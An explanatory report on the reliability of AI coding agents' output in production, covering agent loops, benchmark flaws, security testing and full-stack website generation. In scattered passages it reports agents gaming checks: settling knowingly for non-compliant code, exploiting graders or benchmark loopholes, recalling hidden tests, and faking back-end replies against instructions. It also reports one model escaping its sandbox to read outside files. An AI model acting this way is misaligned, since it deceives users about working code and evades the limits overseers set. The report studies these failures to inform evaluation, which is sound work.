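# Reliability of AI-generated code in production: back-end, security-sensitive and large-scale work

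## What a coding agent does and what production code must do

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) that can read and edit files, run commands and react to the results. An LLM is trained on text and code, and produces its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and build whole applications from a description in plain English. People who have never programmed use them too, often accepting the code with little or no inspection, a practice called vibe coding. The resulting code usually runs. But production code must keep working for strangers, some of whom want to break it, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence that it will.

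Agents grew out of code completion, in which a model finishes a line or a block while the programmer types. Benchmarks from that period, such as HumanEval in 2021, tested models on writing single functions. In October 2026, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 jobs modelled on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 67 of them. Use has grown along with ability. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces left by agents, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by February 2026. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, found such traces in 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed code changes) in its data to 1 December. A month earlier, its *State of the Coding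 Agent Market* (2026) reported 21% of 1,805, so the figure varies by several points between snapshots. These counts are probably too low, because users can turn the traces off. Disclosed use is much lower in the open-source packages that other software most depends on, where *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that the share of commits disclosing AI use rose from 0.48% to 5.32% in the year to July 2026. Nobody has measured the AI-generated share of new code across the whole industry, but Google put its own at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

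### The parts of an application

An online crockery shop with customer accounts and card payments has a front end and a back end. The front end consists of the pages a customer sees, including the basket and the order history, and runs in the customer's browser. The back end runs on the shop's servers. It establishes who is logged in, works out what the basket costs, and keeps lasting records of customers, orders and stock in a database, a program for storing and retrieving data.

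The front end and back end exchange data through an API, which defines the requests one program can send to another and the replies to expect. When a customer opens an old order, the front end sends a request for, say, order 1042, and the back end returns either the order or an error. To process card payments, the shop's back end calls the API of a payment company, which the shop does not control and which is sometimes slow or down. Deployment puts the shop's software on servers the public can reach. Somebody copies the new code across, supplies the secret keys it needs, and changes the layout of the database if the new version expects a different one.

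Beginners often miss that the front end runs on the customer's machine, so the customer can change it, or ignore it and send requests to the API by hand. Even if the page shows the cancel button only on a customer's own orders, that customer can still write a request to cancel somebody else's order 1043, and only a check in the back end can stop it.

### One request through the agent

Suppose the shop's owner types: "Let customers cancel an order and get their money back."

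The owner's sentence goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The harness builds a prompt, which in Codex contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, at the end, the owner's sentence (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command (in some configurations, only after asking the user for permission), adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

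For the shop, the run might go like this:

1. The agent searches the project for "order" and gets a list of files.
2. It reads the back-end file that handles orders and the one that calls the payment company.
3. It adds a "cancel" request to the API, code that asks the payment company for a refund and marks the order as cancelled, and a button on the order page.
4. It writes a test that logs in as a customer, places an order, cancels it and looks for the refund. A stand-in that always answers takes the place of the payment company.
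5. It runs the tests, reads an error about a misspelt field, corrects the field and runs them again.
6. The tests pass, and it sends the owner a short summary of the work.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a similar sequence for the request "fix the failing tests" and groups the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes test output as the main source of feedback for agents repairing programs. The agent proposes a patch, runs the tests and revises the patch based on the results.

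A coding agent can be simple. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a working agent called Ark whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark has five tools (list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, finish), and with GPT-5.4-mini it solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks. Robbes and colleagues rate the LLM as the biggest contributor to an agent's performance. But the LLM retains nothing between queries, so the harness has to resend the history each time, and that history has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can handle in one query. When a long session outgrows the window, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then disappear. This could happen to a rule such as "never refund an order that has shipped" if it appears only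 in the first message, so Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

Nothing in the basic loop measures whether the code is right. Codex ends its turn when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Ark ends when the model requests "finish" or the loop reaches its iteration limit. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn in Claude Code ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that Claude "stops when the work looks done" and that, without a check to run, looking done is the only signal. With such a check, the agent works until the check passes. Users can make this stricter with a script that keeps the turn from ending while tests fail, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. Both methods depend on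 a person or the agent having written the right check.

As a rough rule, an agent stops when the checks it can see pass, though it often keeps working for a while first. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models and scored the intermediate versions of the code with tests the agents never saw. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and tidy up. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, it then submitted the patch it already had 80% to 87% of the time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the changes an agent made after a pass broke more patches than they repaired. More work after a pass did not reliably improve the result for these agents, but the study did not include the strongest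 closed models, which may use the extra steps better.

### What production adds

The owner clicks the new button, sees the refund arrive and is satisfied. Most measurements of coding agents' ability stop at about the same point. Li and colleagues made their Upwork jobs repeatable by replacing client accounts and live deployments with synthetic records and controlled local services. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it leaves out much of what happens to code in a live shop.

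A live shop receives hostile input. Somebody will send a cancel request with another customer's order number, for an order already refunded, or with part of a database command in place of the order number. The shop also has many users at once, and even one user can send overlapping requests, which a test that cancels one order once does not cover. If a customer double-clicks, two copies of the request can arrive a few milliseconds apart, and the code may find the order still open both times and issue two refunds.

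In a partial failure, the back end might request a refund from the payment company, which issues it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the code treats the missing reply as a failure, the order stays open and the crockery ships to a customer who has already been refunded. If the code tries again, it may refund the customer twice. The agent's test didn't cover this case because its stand-in for the payment company always replied.

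Production code must also keep working as its data grows and its features change. An order page that reads through every order in the database to find one customer's is instant with twenty test orders but unusable with several million. If the owner adds gift cards six months later, refund code that assumes every order has exactly one card payment could start sending gift-card money to people's bank accounts. In a January 2026 report on five coding agents, DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, found that the first draft looked great but the application began to break as features accumulated. The most serious and common problems were in error handling and business logic (the rules of the particular business, such as who gets a refund). Code with these problems often appeared to run without errors but did something other than what the user had asked. Those agents are now nearly a year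 old, and the rates of these problems will have changed.

Mistakes in production are also harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit. Anthropic notes that these copies can't reverse actions on databases, APIs and deployments. For example, restoring an earlier version of the refund code would not reverse refunds that had already been issued.

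### Stated and unstated requirements

The owner asked only for cancellation and a refund, which are the stated requirements. The owner did not mention that strangers must not cancel other people's orders, or that one order must not produce two refunds. These are unstated requirements, which the owner would insist on if asked but never thought to write down.

*TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, counts a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the request that states it, and implicit otherwise. It sets aside incidental behaviour, which an existing program happens to have and a new one need not copy, such as the wording of the cancellation email. The boundary between implicit requirements and incidental behaviour is not always clear. For example, shops differ on whether a refund includes postage, so an agent that picks either answer has not obviously failed.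 Protection against strangers is clearly a requirement, because every shop would want it.

One part of the *SWE-Clar* experiment gives an estimate of how much missing information lowers a coding agent's success rate. Li and colleagues ran two of their lower-scoring models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs when it had only the client's incomplete request, 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Missing information therefore caused most of the failures on the incomplete request, though Luna still failed a quarter of the jobs with the full requirements. The 6% probably exaggerates the effect for an ordinary user, because the hidden details included how the tests would call the program and what output they expected, which a human client might be willing to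 adjust afterwards.

Asking questions recovers only part of the loss, partly because agents do not make full use of the answers. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built 480 tasks from open-source projects, removed selected constraints from the descriptions and let agents recover them from a simulated user. The agents usually reproduced the visible behaviour but struggled with hidden constraints and boundary cases. Uncovering more constraints did not necessarily raise the pass rate. The main difficulty was retaining the clarified requirements and turning them into a coherent program. In *SWE-Clar*, too, models violated some requirements in their code that they had explained correctly when questioned (6% to 8% of the 512, depending on the model).

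Security requirements are the ones users most often leave out. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi-K3 had to rewrite the missing part of a Java application that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. The specification asked for each entry to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping" but didn't say how. The agent read eleven files for context, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project and wrote its own test with 27 checks. It then fixed a bug with corrupt archives and extended the test to 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of the import function, but all four hidden attacks succeeded because the agent had used the YAML library's default parser. That parser creates objects of any Java class named by tags in the uploaded file, so whoever wrote the file can choose what the server loads. Claude Fable 5 and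 GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe parser and passed all the tests, including the attacks. Kimi-K3 was careful, but its 33 checks covered the requirements it had been given, which did not include safety against malicious files.

Some unstated requirements are easier to meet than others. Across the six models Wu and colleagues tested, code both worked and withstood attack in 34.3% of attempts when the defence was a local memory check, which careful programmers include out of habit. The figure was 0.7% when the defence was a decision about which data to withhold, though only eight of the 150 scenarios were of that kind. A missing memory check is visible in the code, but whether a customer's phone number may appear in a reply depends on who will read the reply, and the code does not contain that information.

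Agents may skip an implicit requirement even when they recognise it. *TestJack* suggests two reasons: training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests leave out, and harnesses often instruct agents to keep their changes minimal. Agents can also skip stated requirements. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets the requirement, then settle for one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. In one case, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its choice was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and went ahead with it.

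## How generated code is tested and what a pass shows

A coding benchmark consists of tasks and a grader. The model or agent writes code for each task, and the grader runs functional tests, which run the code on set inputs and check that it does what the task asked. The score, or functional pass rate, is the share of tasks on which every test passes. The shop's agent also tested its own cancel button, but it wrote that test itself, whereas a benchmark normally hides its tests from the agent. The oracle is the full set of tests or rules that determines whether a solution counts as correct. In 2026, two of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks turned out to have faulty oracles for a large share of their tasks.

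### Single functions and pass@k

HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks. The model receives a function's name and a description of what it should return, and writes the body. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, but its scoring method, pass@k, is still used.

An LLM picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, testers run n attempts at a task, count the c correct ones and compute

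pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct. For k = 1, the fraction is 7/10 and pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to choose five wrong attempts and 252 ways to choose any five, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. (The more obvious formula, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83. On average it comes out too low when n is small.) The benchmark's score is the mean over all tasks.

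The success rate for someone who accepts the first answer is pass@1, here 0.30. The 0.92 is useful only to someone who can generate five answers and has a good oracle to tell which one is right. The two values can be far apart in practice. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) lists HumanEval scores for CodeGen, an early code model, of 18.6% at k = 1 and 52.2% at k = 100.

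Pass@1 alone also doesn't show whether a second attempt would help. A model with a pass@1 of 30% may solve the same 30% of tasks every time, in which case retrying is useless, or it may solve each task on 30% of attempts, in which case retrying can help.

### Repairs in real repositories

Most programming changes existing code, which HumanEval doesn't test. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The grader then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other group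 passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The tests come from the pull request in which humans fixed the issue, so they were written to check that particular fix, not every possible one.

In 2024, OpenAI and software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The later SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks from public and private projects, including 731 in its public set.

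Scores on Verified and Pro have risen fast. The best result on Verified was 80.9% in February 2026, and by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to R&D World (2026), with Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. On Pro, the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 95% fails only 25 of the 500 tasks on Verified, so the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has a section for Pro but none for Verified.

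### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

OpenAI dropped Verified because of an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the agent wrote the code. One task was to make the Python tool pylint read type hints when it draws diagrams. The human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the task description never mentions it. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes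 one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. The audit makes the scores look odd. If Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, it passed at least 57 of the 82 that a programmer working from the description should rarely pass. Either it guessed what the hidden tests required or its training data included the answers.

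OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, and Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the withdrawal date as 8 July 2026. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

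Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions lower scores on Pro, as on Verified. Weak tests raise scores, because they cover too little of the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. A reader cannot correct a score for the net effect of these errors. The top score is 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones.

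OpenAI had a commercial interest in the retraction. Its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro in June, over 21 points behind Fable 5. The audit is still hard to dismiss, because the human reviewers were stricter than OpenAI's agents, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task.

### Answers the agent already has

SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, so models have likely been trained on them. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that the company had classed as almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not requested in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", decided to implement it, and wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

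To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each task, trying different approaches over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked that its prompts did not reveal them. All three tested models reproduced original fixes or details of the task text. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to Django's username check. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points of a score come from memorization. On Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

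An agent can also find the answer during the test. A Git repository keeps every past version of a project, so a copy made after the issue was fixed contains the human solution, which the agent can read and submit. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access so that the agent cannot look up the fix on GitHub.

The remaining shortcut is to exploit the grader. An agent that can reach the tests can edit them, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Epoch AI tells the model not to change the tests, and it grades the code with the project's original copies. Sandboxes that isolate the agent can fail, though. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low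 in severity.

Scores also depend on the harness, test environment and token limits, so two published scores for the same model can differ. When Epoch AI upgraded all three in February 2026 and reran key models, their results improved significantly.

### Tasks written for the test

DeepSWE, which the startup Datacurve released in late May 2026, avoids several of these problems. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no published fix to memorise or look up. Each task has a hand-written checking program that tests what the code does, not how the agent built it, so a solution doesn't fail just because it gives a function a different name. Every model runs four times through the same simple harness, without internet access, and the leaderboard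 lists pass@1 and pass@4.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE at launch with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. It also reported that Claude Opus exploited a loophole in a benchmark. DeepSWE's tasks were written by hand but still had faults. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a June update, removed unreliable tests and fixed software dependencies that had changed since the tasks were written. Pass rates and model rankings changed little. In the new version, Fable 5 scored 70% (plus or minus 4 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 67% (plus or minus 6), which is too close to rank them. Fable 5 cost about three times as much per task, $21.63 against $7.23.

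### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

A project's maintainers review a patch before merging it into the main version, and they can reject code that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this would happen. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing whether a human or a model had written it.

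Reviewers differ, and some reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

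Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, despite passing the tests. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

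The conditions were harsher than normal review in that the agents could not revise their patches after the first comments, as human contributors usually would. They were more lenient in that METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although real projects often require tests. The patches were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about whole features. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the effect was smaller and could not be distinguished from noise when it counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

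The newest of those models is over a year old. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, covers more recent ones and reports two scores. A "basic" solve ignores design, while a "tasteful" solve must also satisfy a judge of code quality and a list of design preferences for the task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives results for July, which are shown below beside the same two models' results on Pro and DeepSWE.

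| Benchmark, 2026 | What a solution must do | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, June | Pass the project's own tests | 80.0% | 58.6% | R&D World |
| DeepSWE v1.1, June | Pass hand-written checks of behaviour | 70% | 67% | Datacurve |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic, July | Work, with design left out | 46.5% | 56.8% | Ehrenberg |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful, July | Work and meet the design standards | 29.1% | 15.9% | Ehrenberg |

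Fable 5 is far ahead, level or behind, depending on the row. The tasks, harnesses and effort settings also differ, so the oracles don't explain all of the variation. But the last two rows use the same tasks, and the order still reverses. When design counted, Fable 5 kept 63% of its solves and GPT-5.5 kept 28%. METR's maintainers had noticed the same weakness in GPT-5, an earlier model. A judge's verdict on taste is more open to dispute than a failing test, and a shop owner who never reads the code may not care about that verdict until somebody has to change the code.

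Other demanding benchmarks give much lower scores than SWE-bench. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, which applies production standards. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a September test of agents on private code licensed from companies, with jobs such as billing, tax calculation and moving customers between systems. Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, came first with 38.8%. Because the code is private, agents can't have memorised the fixes, and they have to work out company rules for themselves. But Specific Labs designed and ran the test itself, and Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so two or three unusual ones could change the result considerably.

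### Reading the code or attacking it

Passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure. The archive importer that Kimi-K3 wrote for *Last Secure Code Benchmark* passed every functional test but withstood none of the attacks. The two main ways to grade code for such weaknesses automatically are static analysis, which searches the source code for faulty patterns without running it, and security tests, which run an attack against the code and check whether it succeeds.

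CodeQL, a static analysis tool from GitHub, runs queries over source code. A query might look for places where text typed by a customer becomes part of a database command. Each query covers a known type of weakness, usually one with a number in the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). If code is insecure in a way that no query describes, CodeQL reports nothing. In the crockery shop, it would probably miss that the code never checks whether order 1043 belongs to the customer cancelling it. The code looks normal, and detecting the flaw would require a query specifying that each order belongs to a particular customer.

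Automated tools can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the team that built SecurityEval, an early security benchmark whose tasks are each designed to provoke a particular weakness. In code from GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the intended weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The detector in another benchmark, CyberSecEval, did better, catching 79% of the weaknesses that humans had labelled.

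Static analysis can also rate code as secure because the code does nothing. Tessa and colleagues measured this in January 2026 for three methods meant to make models write safer code. They used tasks from CodeSecEval, a set of Python problems with tests for both function and security. One method, SafeCoder, retrains a model on examples of secure code. CodeQL rated 64.8% of its expected outputs as secure, but only 3.0% passed both kinds of test. Another 37.0% did not work at all, and in about a quarter of cases the model produced no code.

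The 3.0% figure is uncertain because the same paper reports 10.2% under a stricter rule, which requires CodeQL, a second static tool, GPT-4o and the tests all to agree. A stricter rule cannot pass more code, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. Both are far below 64.8%. The underlying model, CodeLlama-7B, was small and old even then, and its scores are no guide to current agents. For an agent whose code nearly always runs, broken code would inflate the static rating much less, but static analysis would still miss weaknesses that no query describes.

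PromSec, another of the three methods, shows that code revised to pass a static scan can still be broken or insecure. It has GPT-3.5 write code, scans the result for weaknesses, repairs it and repeats until the scan finds none or it runs out of attempts. CodeQL rated 98.5% of its output secure, but in the tests 60.0% was broken and 13.3% both worked and was secure. In one experiment, Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in the prompt, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". CodeQL's rating rose slightly, to 99.4%, while the share that both worked and was secure fell to 3.1%.

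Running attacks avoids both errors if the grader also runs functional tests on the same code. Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, which runs both kinds of test for each of its 119 tasks in five languages. A sample fails the security part only if it misbehaves under attack, however suspicious it looks. For log injection (CWE-117), a test might submit a username containing a line break and then check whether a forged entry appears in the server's log. Each task comes with two reference solutions. One passes only the functional tests and the other passes every test, which confirms that the task has a secure solution and that insecure code can pass the functional tests.

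The joint pass rate is the share of tasks where the code passes both kinds of test, and the functionality-security gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate. If 80% of an agent's solutions work and 50% both work and withstand the attacks, the gap is 30 percentage points. Someone who judges the code by trying it out will accept all 80%, including the 30% that fail the attacks.

Security tests cover only the attacks their writers thought of. Static analysis needs no running server or test data and can search parts of a program that no test reaches, so it is useful for finding problems before release, but a clean report is weak evidence that code is secure.

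## Front-end prototypes compared with complete applications

Programmers often say that coding agents are good at the front end and bad at everything behind it, and in early 2026 this was roughly true of websites that people requested from an agent and accepted as delivered. It is less convincing as a claim about what the models can do, because in one experiment the same model went from failing most back-end tests to passing most of them when it worked in a different harness.

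One of several explanations for the common impression is that visual faults are easier to notice. If the agent places the crockery shop's shopping basket over the menu, the owner sees the fault as soon as the page loads, and so can an agent with a browser. But the page still looks correct if the agent's code saves an order without the delivery address.

A demonstration also has one user and very little data, so faults that need overlapping requests or a large database do not appear. Even if agents made as many mistakes in the front end as in the back end, the back-end mistakes would be harder to notice and would do more damage, since a double refund costs money while a crooked button is a small annoyance.

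Finally, a page can look finished even though nothing is stored. For example, an online shop can display an order confirmation without saving the order. An agent that checks its work by looking at the page will stop too early, and the back-end code really will be worse.

### Websites that store nothing

*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, FullStack-Bench, has 101 website requests, with 647 front-end, 604 back-end and 389 database tests. In a front-end test, a judging agent clicks through the site and answers yes, partial or no, with half credit for partial. In a back-end test, another judge finds which API requests the site accepts, sends some and decides from the replies whether the function works. In a database test, a model sees the column names and first five rows of every table and decides whether the required data is there.

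The benchmark also logs database activity during each front-end and back-end test. The stricter of its two scores counts a pass only if the log contains the activity that the action requires. Placing an order, for example, should add a row to the orders table.

The results below are percentages for one open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, running in six harnesses. Lu and colleagues built the last harness.

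| Harness | Front end, by the screen | Front end, with log check | Back end, by the replies | Back end, with log check | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4 | 56.0 | 67.2 | 39.6 | 62.0 |
| OpenHands | 45.1 | 40.4 | 64.9 | 35.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9 | 36.2 | 59.3 | 25.8 | 68.4 |
| TDDev | 23.3 | 21.8 | 41.2 | 10.8 | 28.5 |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8 | 20.3 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
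| FullStack-Dev | 67.8 | 64.7 | 83.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

The back end scores higher than the front end in every row when it is judged by its replies alone. With the log check, the front end scores higher for the first five harnesses. The check lowers WebGen-Agent's back-end score by 27.6 points, or about four in ten of its apparent passes, but lowers its front-end score by only 5.4 points. The front-end drop is probably small partly because many front-end actions, such as opening a menu, don't need a database.

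The lost points come from faked replies. In the crockery shop, a faked back end would answer a request for order 1042 with a sample order written into the code, and answer a cancellation with "success" without changing anything. Both replies have the right form, so a judge who sees only the replies would accept them. The agents faked replies against instructions. By default, the five existing harnesses tended to build only a front end, so Lu and colleagues added a prompt that asked for a back end and a database and stated, "No hard-coded or mock data is allowed."

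In many cases the agent set up a database but did not use it. With Qwen-Code, 68.4% of the database tests passed, so most of the required tables existed, but only 25.8% of the back-end tests showed the right activity.

Lu and colleagues also inspected a random sample of 300 errors, 50 from each harness, and sorted them by type:

- **Back end:** faked replies with no use of the database (34.3%), API requests that the agent never implemented (33.3%), failure to connect to the database (19.7%), and a server that did not start (12.7%).
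- **Database:** completely empty (46.7%), missing fields (26.0%), missing tables (19.7%), and related data that did not quite meet the requirement (7.7%).
- **Front end:** missing functions (29.7%), components that did not respond (23.7%), a site that did not start (14.3%), failure to fetch data from the back end (9.7%), errors on submitting a form (9.7%), references to missing files (4.7%), wrong colours (3.0%), missing modules (2.7%) and syntax errors (2.7%).

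Some of the front-end errors are caused by the back end. A page may fail to fetch its data because the server is broken, even if the page's own code is correct.

The judges were fairly reliable. Four volunteers with computing degrees checked 200 results of each kind and agreed with the judges on 90.5% of front-end, 94.0% of back-end and 97.5% of database results. Judging errors could explain much of WebGen-Agent's small front-end drop, but they are far too rare to explain the back-end drop.

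### The same model with better tools

The last row of the table complicates the common claim. The same model scored 39.6% on the back end with WebGen-Agent and 77.8% with FullStack-Dev, and its front-end score rose from 56.0% to 64.7%. A user could hardly have guessed the size of the improvement from the websites' appearance, which scored 3.63 on a five-point scale with WebGen-Agent and 3.72 with FullStack-Dev.

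FullStack-Dev divides the work among three agents. A planning agent first lists the pages, the API requests and the data, including whether each field is a whole number or text. A back-end agent then builds the server and writes a summary of its API. Finally, a front-end agent builds the pages from that summary, so they already have a back end to use.

The back-end agent also has a debugging tool. The agent gives it an address and some data, and the tool starts the server, sends the request and returns the reply and the server's messages. An agent can do this with ordinary commands, but it takes several steps and is easy to get wrong. Without the tool, the back-end agent needed an average of 115.5 rounds of work instead of 74.9. The front-end agent has a similar tool that clicks through the site in a browser and reports any error messages and which click caused them.

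To see what each part contributed, Lu and colleagues removed them in turn. Without the back-end tool, the back-end score fell from 77.8% to 57.9%. With one agent doing everything, it fell to 61.4%, and the database score fell from 77.9% to 63.5%. Removing the front-end tool cost 12.8 points on the front end and almost nothing on the back end. (Removing both tools left the back end at 61.9%, slightly better than removing only its own, so differences of a few points mean little.)

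The experiment supports the explanation based on feedback. A browser shows an agent what is wrong with a page, and the debugging tool does much the same for a server. But even without either tool, FullStack-Dev's back end scored 22 points higher than WebGen-Agent's, so planning, the order of work and other differences between the harnesses must matter too.

The back-end and front-end tests differ in difficulty, so the scores of 77.8% and 64.7% are hard to compare and do not show that back ends are easier. The gain from 39.6% to 77.8% avoids this problem because both scores come from the same tests. However, Lu and colleagues designed both the winning harness and the benchmark, and may have unintentionally fitted one to the other. Passing these tests shows that the requested functions work and use the database, but not that the server would refuse to show a stranger somebody else's order.

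### Applications with logins, payments and email

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested whole applications. The benchmark has 100 short descriptions, worded as a non-programmer might word them, of applications such as one for reserving parking or one for approving purchases. Half are public and half are held back for the test. The agent has up to five hours, a terminal, a browser and three ready-made services: Supabase for the database and logins, Stripe in test mode for card payments, and MailHog for catching outgoing emails. A browser agent then works through tasks such as signing up, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out.

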